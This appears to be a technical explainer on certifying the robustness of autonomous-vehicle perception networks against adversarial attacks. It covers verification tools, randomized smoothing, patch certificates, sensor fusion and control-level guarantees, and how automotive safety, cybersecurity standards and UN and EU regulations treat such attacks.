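W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The lower and upper bounds swap for negative weights because the largest input then gives the smallest product. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other sign, no change within the budget can alter the answer.

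The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ranges. Suppose a pixel value between 0.4 and 0.6 feeds two neurons that both copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the interval method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the copies as independent. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

Other methods keep track of how each value depends on the inputs, so the two copies cancel. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), a study of wireless communication, describes interval propagation as the fastest method but the one with the loosest bounds. α-CROWN takes longer but gives the tightest bounds among methods that don't split the problem. A verifier can also split a range in two and bound each half separately. This can settle cases that a single calculation can't,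 but the number of ranges to check may double with every split.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on a July 2026 competition between thirteen verifiers. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines tight bounds with splitting.

| Task | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
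|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large photograph classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The test covered three traffic-sign classifiers, two of which were more than 95 per cent accurate on ordinary German signs. In each case, the tools had to determine whether changing every pixel in one picture by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels could alter the classifier's answer. No tool proved in any case that it could not, though the test used only three pictures per network. These networks reduce many of their internal values to +1 or −1 to save computing power, and the jumps between those two values are probably hard to bound tightly.

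The detector did much better, partly because its developers had used adversarial training. But it is a simplified version of YOLOv2 that takes 52-by-52-pixel images, and a two-megapixel camera frame has more than 700 times as many pixels. The proof guarantees that at least one box will still detect the same object with enough confidence. It covers the network's raw output, before duplicate removal and tracking.

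α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, so network size is not the only obstacle to a proof. Some of those cases allowed the attacker to change only a single pixel.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In the cruise-control task, α,β-CROWN produced 34 proofs for the 50 cases and two other tools found 17 counterexamples, so at least one case must have received both a proof and a counterexample. The rules allow such a conflict if the counterexample works only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001. The organisers also recorded incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner.

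A proof of this kind takes far too long to compute for every frame. On six networks trained to make proofs easier, α,β-CROWN left 5 per cent of 60,000 cases undecided after spending 1,000 seconds on each. Engineers can still use it to assess a network before release, but the proofs apply only to the test images, not to the frames a car records later.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a sealed box, so it also works on networks that are too large for tight bounds. The software adds random noise to the picture many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise on each pixel value has a standard deviation of σ. If the network would answer A for a share pA of all possible noisy copies, and its second most common answer has a share of pB, the smoothed answer remains A for any change to the picture smaller than

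R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The formula works because a small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions largely overlap, so the shares can't change much.

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, and the certified radius R is about 0.32. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.32 evenly over all of them, each value moves by about a fifth of one brightness level.

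A patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 colour values, and the attacker can change each by up to 1. The total change can therefore reach √7,500, or about 87, which is 270 times the certified radius. To cover the patch with the same shares, σ would have to be about 68, which is enough noise to make the picture unrecognisable.

Sampling limits the radius further because the software can only estimate pA and pB and has to use a lower confidence limit for pA and an upper one for pB. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives this version of the formula. At 99.9 per cent confidence and σ = 0.25, 100 copies that all agree give a radius of at most 0.38, and 100,000 copies give 0.95. If the network takes 10 milliseconds per copy, 100,000 copies take about 17 minutes. A car with 33 milliseconds per frame could process only three copies one after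 another, too few for any certificate at that confidence. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this running time the method's main weakness.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the usual remedy of training the network on noisy images. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the detail the network needs.

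A detector also outputs numbers, such as the position of a box. Median smoothing replaces each number with its median over the noisy copies. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that median smoothing guarantees an upper and a lower bound on the output for every input change within a given radius. If the radius equals σ, the bounds are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles of the outputs for noisy copies of the original input. For example, if those percentiles of a distance estimate are 28 and 33 metres, an attacker within the radius can't move the median outside that range. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) notes that removing the noise before running the network improves accuracy in object detection. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies smoothing to the step that estimates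 where other road users will go.

A theorem's guarantee applies only if the program follows the theorem. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examined AuditVotes, a published method that discards noisy copies on which the network is unsure. The program calculated each label's share of the remaining copies, but the proof needed each label's share of all copies. Suppose the method keeps 400 of 1,000 copies, and the network labels 380 of them "stop" and 20 "yield". With σ = 0.25 and ignoring sampling error, the shares of the remaining copies give a radius of 0.41, while the shares of all 1,000 copies, 0.38 and 0.02, give only 0.22.

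### Certificates against patches

A sticker can completely change the few pixels it covers. For patch certificates, S(x) therefore contains every picture that differs from x only within one region of a stated size, wherever that region lies and whatever it contains.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds on PatchCleanser, a method that covers parts of the picture with masks. Every permitted patch must fit entirely under at least one mask. Suppose a classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, one mask hides it completely, and the masked picture is identical to the clean picture under the same mask. The label is therefore correct whichever second mask the software adds.

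A different first mask may leave the patch visible and produce a wrong label. But one of the possible second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. The software returns the label that stays the same under every second mask, so it doesn't return the wrong one. The guarantee holds for any pattern on the patch, even if the attacker knows the masks and the network's weights. It assumes that there is a single patch, no larger than the masks allow for, and that the classifier can still recognise the object with two parts of the picture covered.

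*PatchDEMUX* (2025) uses a six-by-six set of masks and assumes that the patch covers about 2 per cent of the picture. It extends the guarantee to pictures with several labels, such as "pedestrian" and "car", but does not locate the objects. A set of 36 masks has 630 pairs, so checking each mask alone and each pair takes 666 runs of the network, or 6.7 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. If the network gives the same result with each of the 36 single masks, the software can stop after 0.36 seconds, in which time a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 5 metres.

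The older certificates also have a gap that matters on the road, where the picture may already contain a patch. The usual check passes only if every masked version of the picture gets the same label as the unmasked one. If a patch has changed the label, the mask that hides the patch changes the label back, so the check always fails. The software may still recover the correct label, but it can't certify it.

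MRCert closes this gap by using up to four masks. It can certify a label if a first mask restores that label and the label stays the same under every choice of three further masks. Zhou and colleagues report that MRCert certified 35.1 per cent of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, with a patch 16 pixels wide. PatchCURE, the best earlier method, certified none. The extra masks require more computation, since there are 58,905 ways to choose four of 36 masks. None of these figures come from a driving task.

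### What a patch certificate promises for a detector

A detector has to find each object in a picture, whereas a classifier only labels the whole. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the picture with vertical and horizontal lines and runs an ordinary detector separately on each side of each line. If a patch does not touch a given line, one side of that line is free of it. The detector can find a pedestrian there if enough of them is visible. The software then adds the boxes found on the separate sides to those from the full picture and removes duplicates.

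The guarantee concerns the share of the true box that the reported box covers:

IoA = area of overlap / area of the true box

The method guarantees a box with the correct label and an IoA above a chosen threshold. Unlike intersection over union, IoA does not penalise a box for being too large. The box may also be too small. If it covers only the upper half of a pedestrian 20 metres away, software that estimates distance from the height of the box would place the pedestrian at 40 metres, and the car could brake late despite the certified detection.

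The guarantee also covers only attacks that hide objects. An attacker can instead make the system detect an object that isn't there, and a defense that accepts bounding boxes from any half of the image gives these false detections more chances to occur. This would be a particular problem in cars that remember signs, because the car has to detect a fake sign only once.

The method lowered performance on ordinary pictures by about 1 per cent. With ten lines in each direction, it would need 40 extra detector runs per frame, which would take 0.4 seconds at 10 milliseconds each.

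The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on where the attacker puts the patch. *DetectorGuard* (2021), an earlier defense, measured certified recall, the share of real objects whose detection the method can guarantee. On KITTI, a data set of street scenes, certified recall was 32.0 per cent for patches far from the object, 11.1 per cent for patches close to it and 2.1 per cent for patches on it. These figures assume a detector that makes no mistakes on clean pictures.

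Xiang and colleagues report two to six times as many certified objects as DetectorGuard across their tests, but even six times 2.1 per cent is only about 13 per cent. A sticker on a stop sign is the hardest case, because any mask that hides the sticker also hides part of the sign. In the outdoor test in *AdROD* (2026), a printed patch on a stop sign had no effect beyond 12 metres, but between 8 and 4 metres it hid the sign from an undefended detector every time. A certificate for one small patch does not cover the 2018 attack, which used two separate stickers.

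### What robustness costs in accuracy

Ladner and colleagues report normal and certified accuracy for networks that classify small photographs into ten classes. The training method favored networks whose answers were easy to prove. A case counts as undecided if α,β-CROWN could neither prove nor refute it within 1,000 seconds.

| Budget per pixel | Network | Normal accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
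|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Preparing the standard network for the larger budget lowered its normal accuracy by 26 percentage points. At the smaller budget, the standard network has higher certified accuracy than the wide network, but this ranking depends partly on which network is easier to analyze. Either could be more robust, since the standard network's true worst-case accuracy lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent and the wide network's lies between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent.

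Whether a model must lose accuracy to resist attack depends on the data. For example, two types of road sign might differ in one bold feature and 100 faint ones. The bold feature has the value +1 or −1 and indicates the right type 90 per cent of the time. Each faint feature averages +0.2 for one type and −0.2 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A model that averages the faint features is right 97.7 per cent of the time. If an attacker can shift every feature by 0.4, the faint features on average indicate the wrong type, and the model's accuracy falls to 2.3 per cent. A model that uses only the bold feature is right 90 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

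In this example, robustness lowers normal accuracy by about 8 percentage points. The conflict disappears if the bold feature is always right. It also disappears if the attacker can shift each feature by only 0.05, because the faint features then still give 93 per cent accuracy. People can still recognise nearly everything in real pictures after a change of 8/255 per pixel, so a system that is both accurate and robust to changes of that size is possible in principle. The large loss in the table is therefore probably due more to current training methods than to a mathematical limit.

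### Three sensors and one attacker

Carmakers can also try to make errors rare by using several sensors. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the usual argument for redundancy, that a second sensor provides a fallback if the first malfunctions. If a camera, a LiDAR and a radar each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, the chance that all three miss seems to be

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

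or once in a billion. This is correct only if the failures are independent. In general, the second factor must be the chance that the LiDAR misses when the camera has already missed, and the third must be the chance that the radar misses when both others have. If we know only that each sensor misses once in 1,000 encounters, the chance that all three miss together could be anything from zero to one in 1,000.

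Sensors can fail together even without an attacker. Suppose three sensors miss objects only in the most difficult 1 per cent of encounters, where each independently misses one time in ten. Each misses once in 1,000 encounters overall, but all three miss together once in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the one-in-a-billion rate obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates as if they were independent. Test drives can't confirm a rate as low as one in a billion, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 3 billion encounters without a joint miss.

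An attacker can deliberately make the sensors fail together. If an attacker blinds all three in one encounter in a million, the joint failure rate is at least one in a million, however reliable the sensors are otherwise, and that average does not describe the risk to a pedestrian in an attacked encounter.

The tests with altered thermal images showed that fusion can add another dependency. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that in many designs, corrupted data from one sensor can severely degrade what the software gets from the other.

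A better argument starts from a limit on what the attacker can do instead of multiplying probabilities. If the attacker can corrupt at most one of three sensors, and the other two detect the pedestrian, a majority vote gives the right answer. Engineers then have to justify the one-sensor limit, for instance by showing that no single device or object can mislead two sensors.

*COMMIT* (2024) certifies the fused output of a camera and a LiDAR. The attacker can transform the scene in any way within a stated limit. The limit applies to the transformation, such as the angle of a rotation, rather than to individual pixels. The certificate can guarantee that the system will detect the vehicle ahead with at least a given confidence, or that the reported box will overlap the true one by at least a given amount. The second guarantee is closer than ObjectSeeker's to what a planner needs. Neither covers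 a patch with arbitrary content or false LiDAR points outside the permitted transformations.

### From perception to the brakes

A guarantee for the whole car needs a bound on the perception error, a bound on the time until the result arrives, and a controller that remains safe under both. For a car approaching a stationary pedestrian, the distance at which perception must first report them is at least

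v · τ + v²/(2a) + e

where v is the speed, τ the longest delay before braking starts, a the braking rate and e the largest amount by which perception may overestimate the distance. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking of 8 metres per second squared and an error of 3 metres, that makes 2.8 + 12.1 + 3, or 17.9 metres.

The hardest number to supply is e, because experiments such as those of Chen and colleagues on openpilot measure average errors under particular attacks rather than the maximum. The time bound requires limits on the tracker's work and on hardware delays. Gu and colleagues add that the effect of a late result depends on what the system does while it waits, so a guarantee must also cover that response.

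Error and delay can also combine. Suppose a lane-keeping controller removes half of the reported sideways offset at every step. If the car's true offset is d and the report is wrong by ε, the next offset is

d − ½ · (d + ε)

With errors of at most 0.6 metres, a car that starts in the centre of its lane never drifts more than 0.6 metres off centre. If every report arrives one step late, the controller corrects an offset that has since changed, and an attacker who times the errors well can push the car up to 1.0 metre off centre. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so the same error bound guarantees that it stays in its lane with fresh reports but not with late ones.

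*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) examines a lane-keeping system that uses a real perception network, LaneNet, to find the lane markings and a standard steering controller to follow them. The safety requirement is that the car never crosses the lane boundaries, which the study assumes are straight. Proving this by tracing the effect of every pixel through the network and then the car's motion would be very difficult, so such work usually replaces the network with a simpler description of its possible errors.

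One source of that description is conformal prediction, which uses errors recorded in past runs to bound the next one. With 99 recorded errors, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the next error will be no larger than the 95th smallest, provided that it arises in the same way as the others. An attacker who chooses the input breaks that condition, which a test-set score also depends on. The bound then no longer holds, and neither does any proof about the controller that relies on it.

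Conformal bounds can also be too cautious. If perception is accurate to within half a metre nearby and 3 metres far away, a single bound of 3 metres makes the controller look unsafe where it isn't. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) let the bound depend on the vehicle's state and obtained tighter guarantees on mountain car, a simple test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method to a tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR.

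*VISION-SLS* (2026) plans the path and designs the controller together. In tests on another small racing car, which uses 64 LiDAR readings for perception, it was safe 100 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent reported for an earlier method. Its guarantee holds only if the bound on the perception error is valid. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) also assumes a bound on the perception error, and calculates which states a vehicle could reach. It gives tighter results than older tools but leaves more complex perception systems to future work.

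*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models perception errors as random. It gives an upper bound on the car's long-run error and a condition under which its motion is stable. The stability is mean-square, meaning that it holds on average over random errors, so it does not cover a sequence of errors chosen by an attacker.

Connecting these results to the certificates for perception would require a proven bound, in metres, on the distance error that a printed patch or a false LiDAR echo can cause. Median smoothing bounds a numerical output, but only for very small changes to the image. ObjectSeeker covers patches, but it guarantees only that a box will cover part of the pedestrian, which does not usefully limit the distance error. Its extra detector runs would also increase the delay τ.

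The gap is larger for networks that compute a driving path directly from camera images. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that formal verification of such networks lags far behind testing on benchmarks. It recommends separate software that monitors or restricts the planner while the car drives. A simple braking rule would be much easier to prove correct than the whole network, but it would still need a distance measurement that the attacker can't falsify.

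## What safety and security standards accept as evidence

Carmakers need approval from a public authority to sell a car in much of the world, but they do not have to prove that their perception software withstands attack. Their engineers usually follow international standards when they prepare the evidence for approval. These standards sort hazards by cause. A deliberately fooled sensor is hard to classify this way, because the sensor works as designed and the danger comes from outside the car.

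### Faults, limits and attacks

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a failed memory chip or a programming error. The manufacturer rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where they could occur, and how well a driver could prevent them. The ratings determine a safety integrity level from A to D. At level D, the strictest, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate a system's rate of such failures from the failure rates of its components. A camera that records an altered stop sign is working correctly, so a car could meet the target and still run the sign.

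ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from a system's performance limits rather than from failures, according to BSI, the British standards body. Engineers call protection against these hazards the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The manufacturer looks for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or fog, and tests the system under the ones it knows about. It then uses further driving and simulation to argue that the unknown ones are rare enough. ISO's published scope includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but excludes cybersecurity threats.

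ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI in road vehicles. The manufacturer argues that its choice of training data, its tests and its monitoring after release keep the risk from wrong outputs acceptably low. Resistance to small changes in the input can be part of that argument, but the manufacturer sets the requirement for its own system.

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering, covers deliberate attacks. Its central method is a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which the manufacturer lists what an attacker could damage and how, then rates each risk. LDRA's *ISO/SAE 21434 software certification for automotive cybersecurity*, a guide from a seller of testing tools, explains that the ratings for physical harm use the same measure as ISO 26262. ISO/SAE 21434 adds ratings for financial, operational and privacy damage. A manufacturer can list a misled sensor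 as a threat and rate the risk, but the standard does not set a level of performance that the sensor must keep.

### One heat source, two assessments

In the thermal-camera experiments, a hot object made a nearby pedestrian so dark in the image that detectors missed them. Suppose the hot object is the exhaust of a parked lorry. This is a natural condition, so it falls under ISO 21448, and the manufacturer has to consider how often it occurs. If such an object is in view in one of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the detector then misses the pedestrian 90 per cent of the time, the share of encounters with a miss caused by heat is

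0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009

or about one in 11,000. The manufacturer could add a second sensor, change the image processing or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose somebody puts an equally hot object beside a pedestrian crossing to cause an accident. For people on that crossing, the first factor rises from 0.0001 to 1, and the detector misses nine out of ten of them. The camera and the network are unchanged, but a different standard applies. Aaryan and Zhou assign deliberate manipulation of the heat image to cybersecurity risk assessment, in line with ISO's exclusion.

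Both assessments depend on the miss rate while the heat source is present, which is 0.9. The safety engineers can include it in an average over all encounters, and the security engineers may never need it if they rate the attack as too difficult to worry about. Each team could therefore finish its work without stating how well the car detects pedestrians during an attack.

A defense against attacks can create a safety problem of its own. For example, a filter that suppresses heat reflections in the lens might also darken the image of a real pedestrian. Aaryan and Zhou place such side effects under ISO 21448 and recommend that tests measure both resistance to false heat patterns and the number of real hazards missed when the other sensors are unreliable.

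In a thesis based on more than ten years in industry, Piatek (2025) argues for using common tools to analyse safety and cybersecurity together. For the thermal camera, safety and security engineers could share one table of miss rates for different source temperatures, distances and light conditions. The safety engineers would weight each entry by how often its conditions occur, while the security engineers would look for the highest miss rate an attacker could cause.

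### A threat analysis for pedestrian detection at night

A threat analysis starts with an asset, which here is the correctness of the pedestrian list that the detector passes to the tracker. The possible damage is a collision with a pedestrian, which gets the highest impact rating, "severe". In the attack path, a heat source in the camera's view darkens the image, the detector misses the pedestrian, and the planner receives no correction from another sensor.

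The next step is to rate the feasibility of the attack. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives an example scale that adds up points for the effort an attacker needs. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies this scale to the heat attack before and after researchers publish a description of it. The categories chosen in each row are illustrative.

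| Factor | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the camera | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 34 | 12 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |

The manufacturer combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. In a typical matrix, a severe impact gives a risk of 2 when feasibility is very low and 5 when it is high. The manufacturer can then avoid the risk, for instance by not offering the function at night, reduce it with a technical defense, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it and record the reasons. Many manufacturers would retain a risk of 2.

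At a risk of 5, the manufacturer would probably change the image processing and require a check against LiDAR. An attacker would then need more time and expertise to deceive both sensors, so feasibility might return to very low and the remaining risk to 2. The risk value falls because the attack is harder to carry out, but it does not measure how often the car would miss a pedestrian during a successful attack.

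A worst-case bound, such as a robustness certificate, does not depend on the attacker's skill or resources. In the example, publication changed the rating from 34 points to 12 although nothing in the car had changed, whereas a valid bound would have stayed the same. The rating also covers only the attack paths that the analysts thought of. However, a bound does not measure how likely attackers are to exceed its budget, and a feasibility rating can help engineers decide which budgets justify the work of a proof.

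### What an approval authority checks

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. Its requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. Great Britain has required compliance for most new vehicle types since 1 June 2026, a date the agency announced in *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

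*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) first requires the manufacturer to obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management processes, valid for at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then perform an "exhaustive" risk assessment, implement "proportionate" mitigations and test them. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on risks that the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer rates an attack's feasibility as low, the authority is therefore less likely to test the measures against it.

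An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Several resemble the attacks described in earlier sections, although the annex does not mention adversarial examples or altered road signs.

| Attack | Nearest threat in the annex | Mitigation listed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat or light aimed at a sensor | Manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet on a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
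| Radio interference with a sensor | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Spying or memory overload by an entertainment app | Corrupted or poorly secured third-party software | Check and authenticate software, limit risks from third-party software |
| Copying a network from its emissions | Extraction of proprietary software | Access control |
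| Flooding the tracker with false objects | Denial of service, for example by flooding the internal network | Detect the attack and recover |

Some of these mitigations do not fit perception attacks. An attacker can use a heater at the roadside without access to the car, and can record a chip's emissions with an antenna without defeating the chip's access control. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to find another appropriate one. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, but lists this beside entries on falsified driving records, such as mileage and speed. For a camera, this comparison would mean sensor fusion, which has weaknesses that attacks have exposed.

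The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", so the rules can cover an altered stop sign even though the annex omits it. Any dispute is more likely to be about what counts as proportionate. The regulation sets no minimum detection rate for a camera under attack. Each approval authority decides what performance it expects for each requirement and shares its criteria with the other authorities through a secure database. Italy's transport ministry published its approach in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), with separate procedures for the management certificate and the vehicle approval.

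After approval, the manufacturer has to keep the risk assessment current and report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its mitigations still work. These duties last until no vehicles of the type remain on the road. If researchers publish an attack that raises a feasibility rating from very low to high, the manufacturer therefore has to revisit its decision to retain the risk.

According to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group was considering separate approvals for components under the regulation in September 2026. With such an approval, a thermal camera could come with its own security evidence. The carmaker would still have to find out how an attack on the camera affects the carmaker's own detector and planner.

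### Readings that the chip needs to protect itself

The telemetry measurements showed that temperature and power readings can reveal which network a computer is running. Aaryan and Zhou propose that manufacturers include this leak in the threat analysis. The analysis would treat the readings as the asset, an app that collects them as the attack path, and the lack of a record of who can read which data as the vulnerability. They do not claim that the standards already list these readings.

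To find the gaps, they suggest an inventory for each chip that would record which programs may use each reading, how often, at what precision and how long they may keep the data. They also want the readings included in the analysis of freedom from interference under ISO 26262. That analysis normally examines whether less critical software can disturb safety functions, for instance by overwriting their memory. Including programs that only observe those functions would extend the analysis from safety to confidentiality.

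The obvious treatment is to hide the readings, but that could disrupt thermal management and so delay perception. A manufacturer could rate the leak as moderate financial or privacy damage and late detection of a pedestrian as severe safety damage. It could then reasonably tolerate the leak rather than accept a defense that interferes with cooling.

A carmaker can avoid most of this conflict by coarsening or delaying the values only for other software. Some information can still leak, because many processors also interrupt running programs when their temperature crosses a threshold. Aaryan and Zhou cite an attack, ThermalScope, that used the timing of these interrupts to identify neural networks with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Switching the interrupts off would weaken the chip's thermal protection, so the threat analysis has to record them as a remaining risk.

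### New UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for the first worldwide rules on automated driving systems. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that cars approved under the 1958 agreement can be sold in the other participating countries without further checks. The US, Canada and China use the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Its members are expected to bring the rules into national law but may decline with a written explanation, according to *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

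The version for the 1958 agreement, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month period for objections on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect at once unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object by the end of January 2027. The new rules don't cover driver assistance, which has its own regulation, the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024).

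Under the new global rules, manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough to sell. They will also need an audited safety management system, credible tests and monitoring of cars in use. In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments*, Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

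The safety case is the natural place for a manufacturer to state how well perception works during an attack. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that the human benchmark covers reasonably foreseeable and preventable injuries. A heater that blinds a thermal camera does not stop a human driver from seeing a pedestrian in the headlights, so a car that depended on that camera could fall below the benchmark. A manufacturer would struggle to call an attack unforeseeable after researchers had published it. But the same summary says cybersecurity should be handled consistently with Regulation 155, so a manufacturer could leave attacks out of its performance figures and refer to its cybersecurity approval instead.

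The guidance on such questions is still changing. One proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would widen a category of reportable incidents from the compromise of a safety-relevant control unit to any cybersecurity threat to such a unit. An altered sign doesn't compromise a control unit, but the wider wording might cover it, depending on how authorities interpret "threat". A new UN working group will discuss the safety-case provisions in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

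### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against adversarial examples, manipulated training data and attacks on confidentiality. However, most of the Act does not apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in a car, because cars have their own approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws.

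The effect on perception therefore depends on how the Commission turns the general wording into vehicle rules. It could require a process, such as the repeated robustness assessments throughout a model's life that Dede and colleagues recommended in 2021. This process can adapt to new attacks without a change in the law. The Commission could instead require a measured result, such as a maximum miss rate under specified attacks. An authority could then compare two cars, but manufacturers might design their defenses around those attacks and neglect others.
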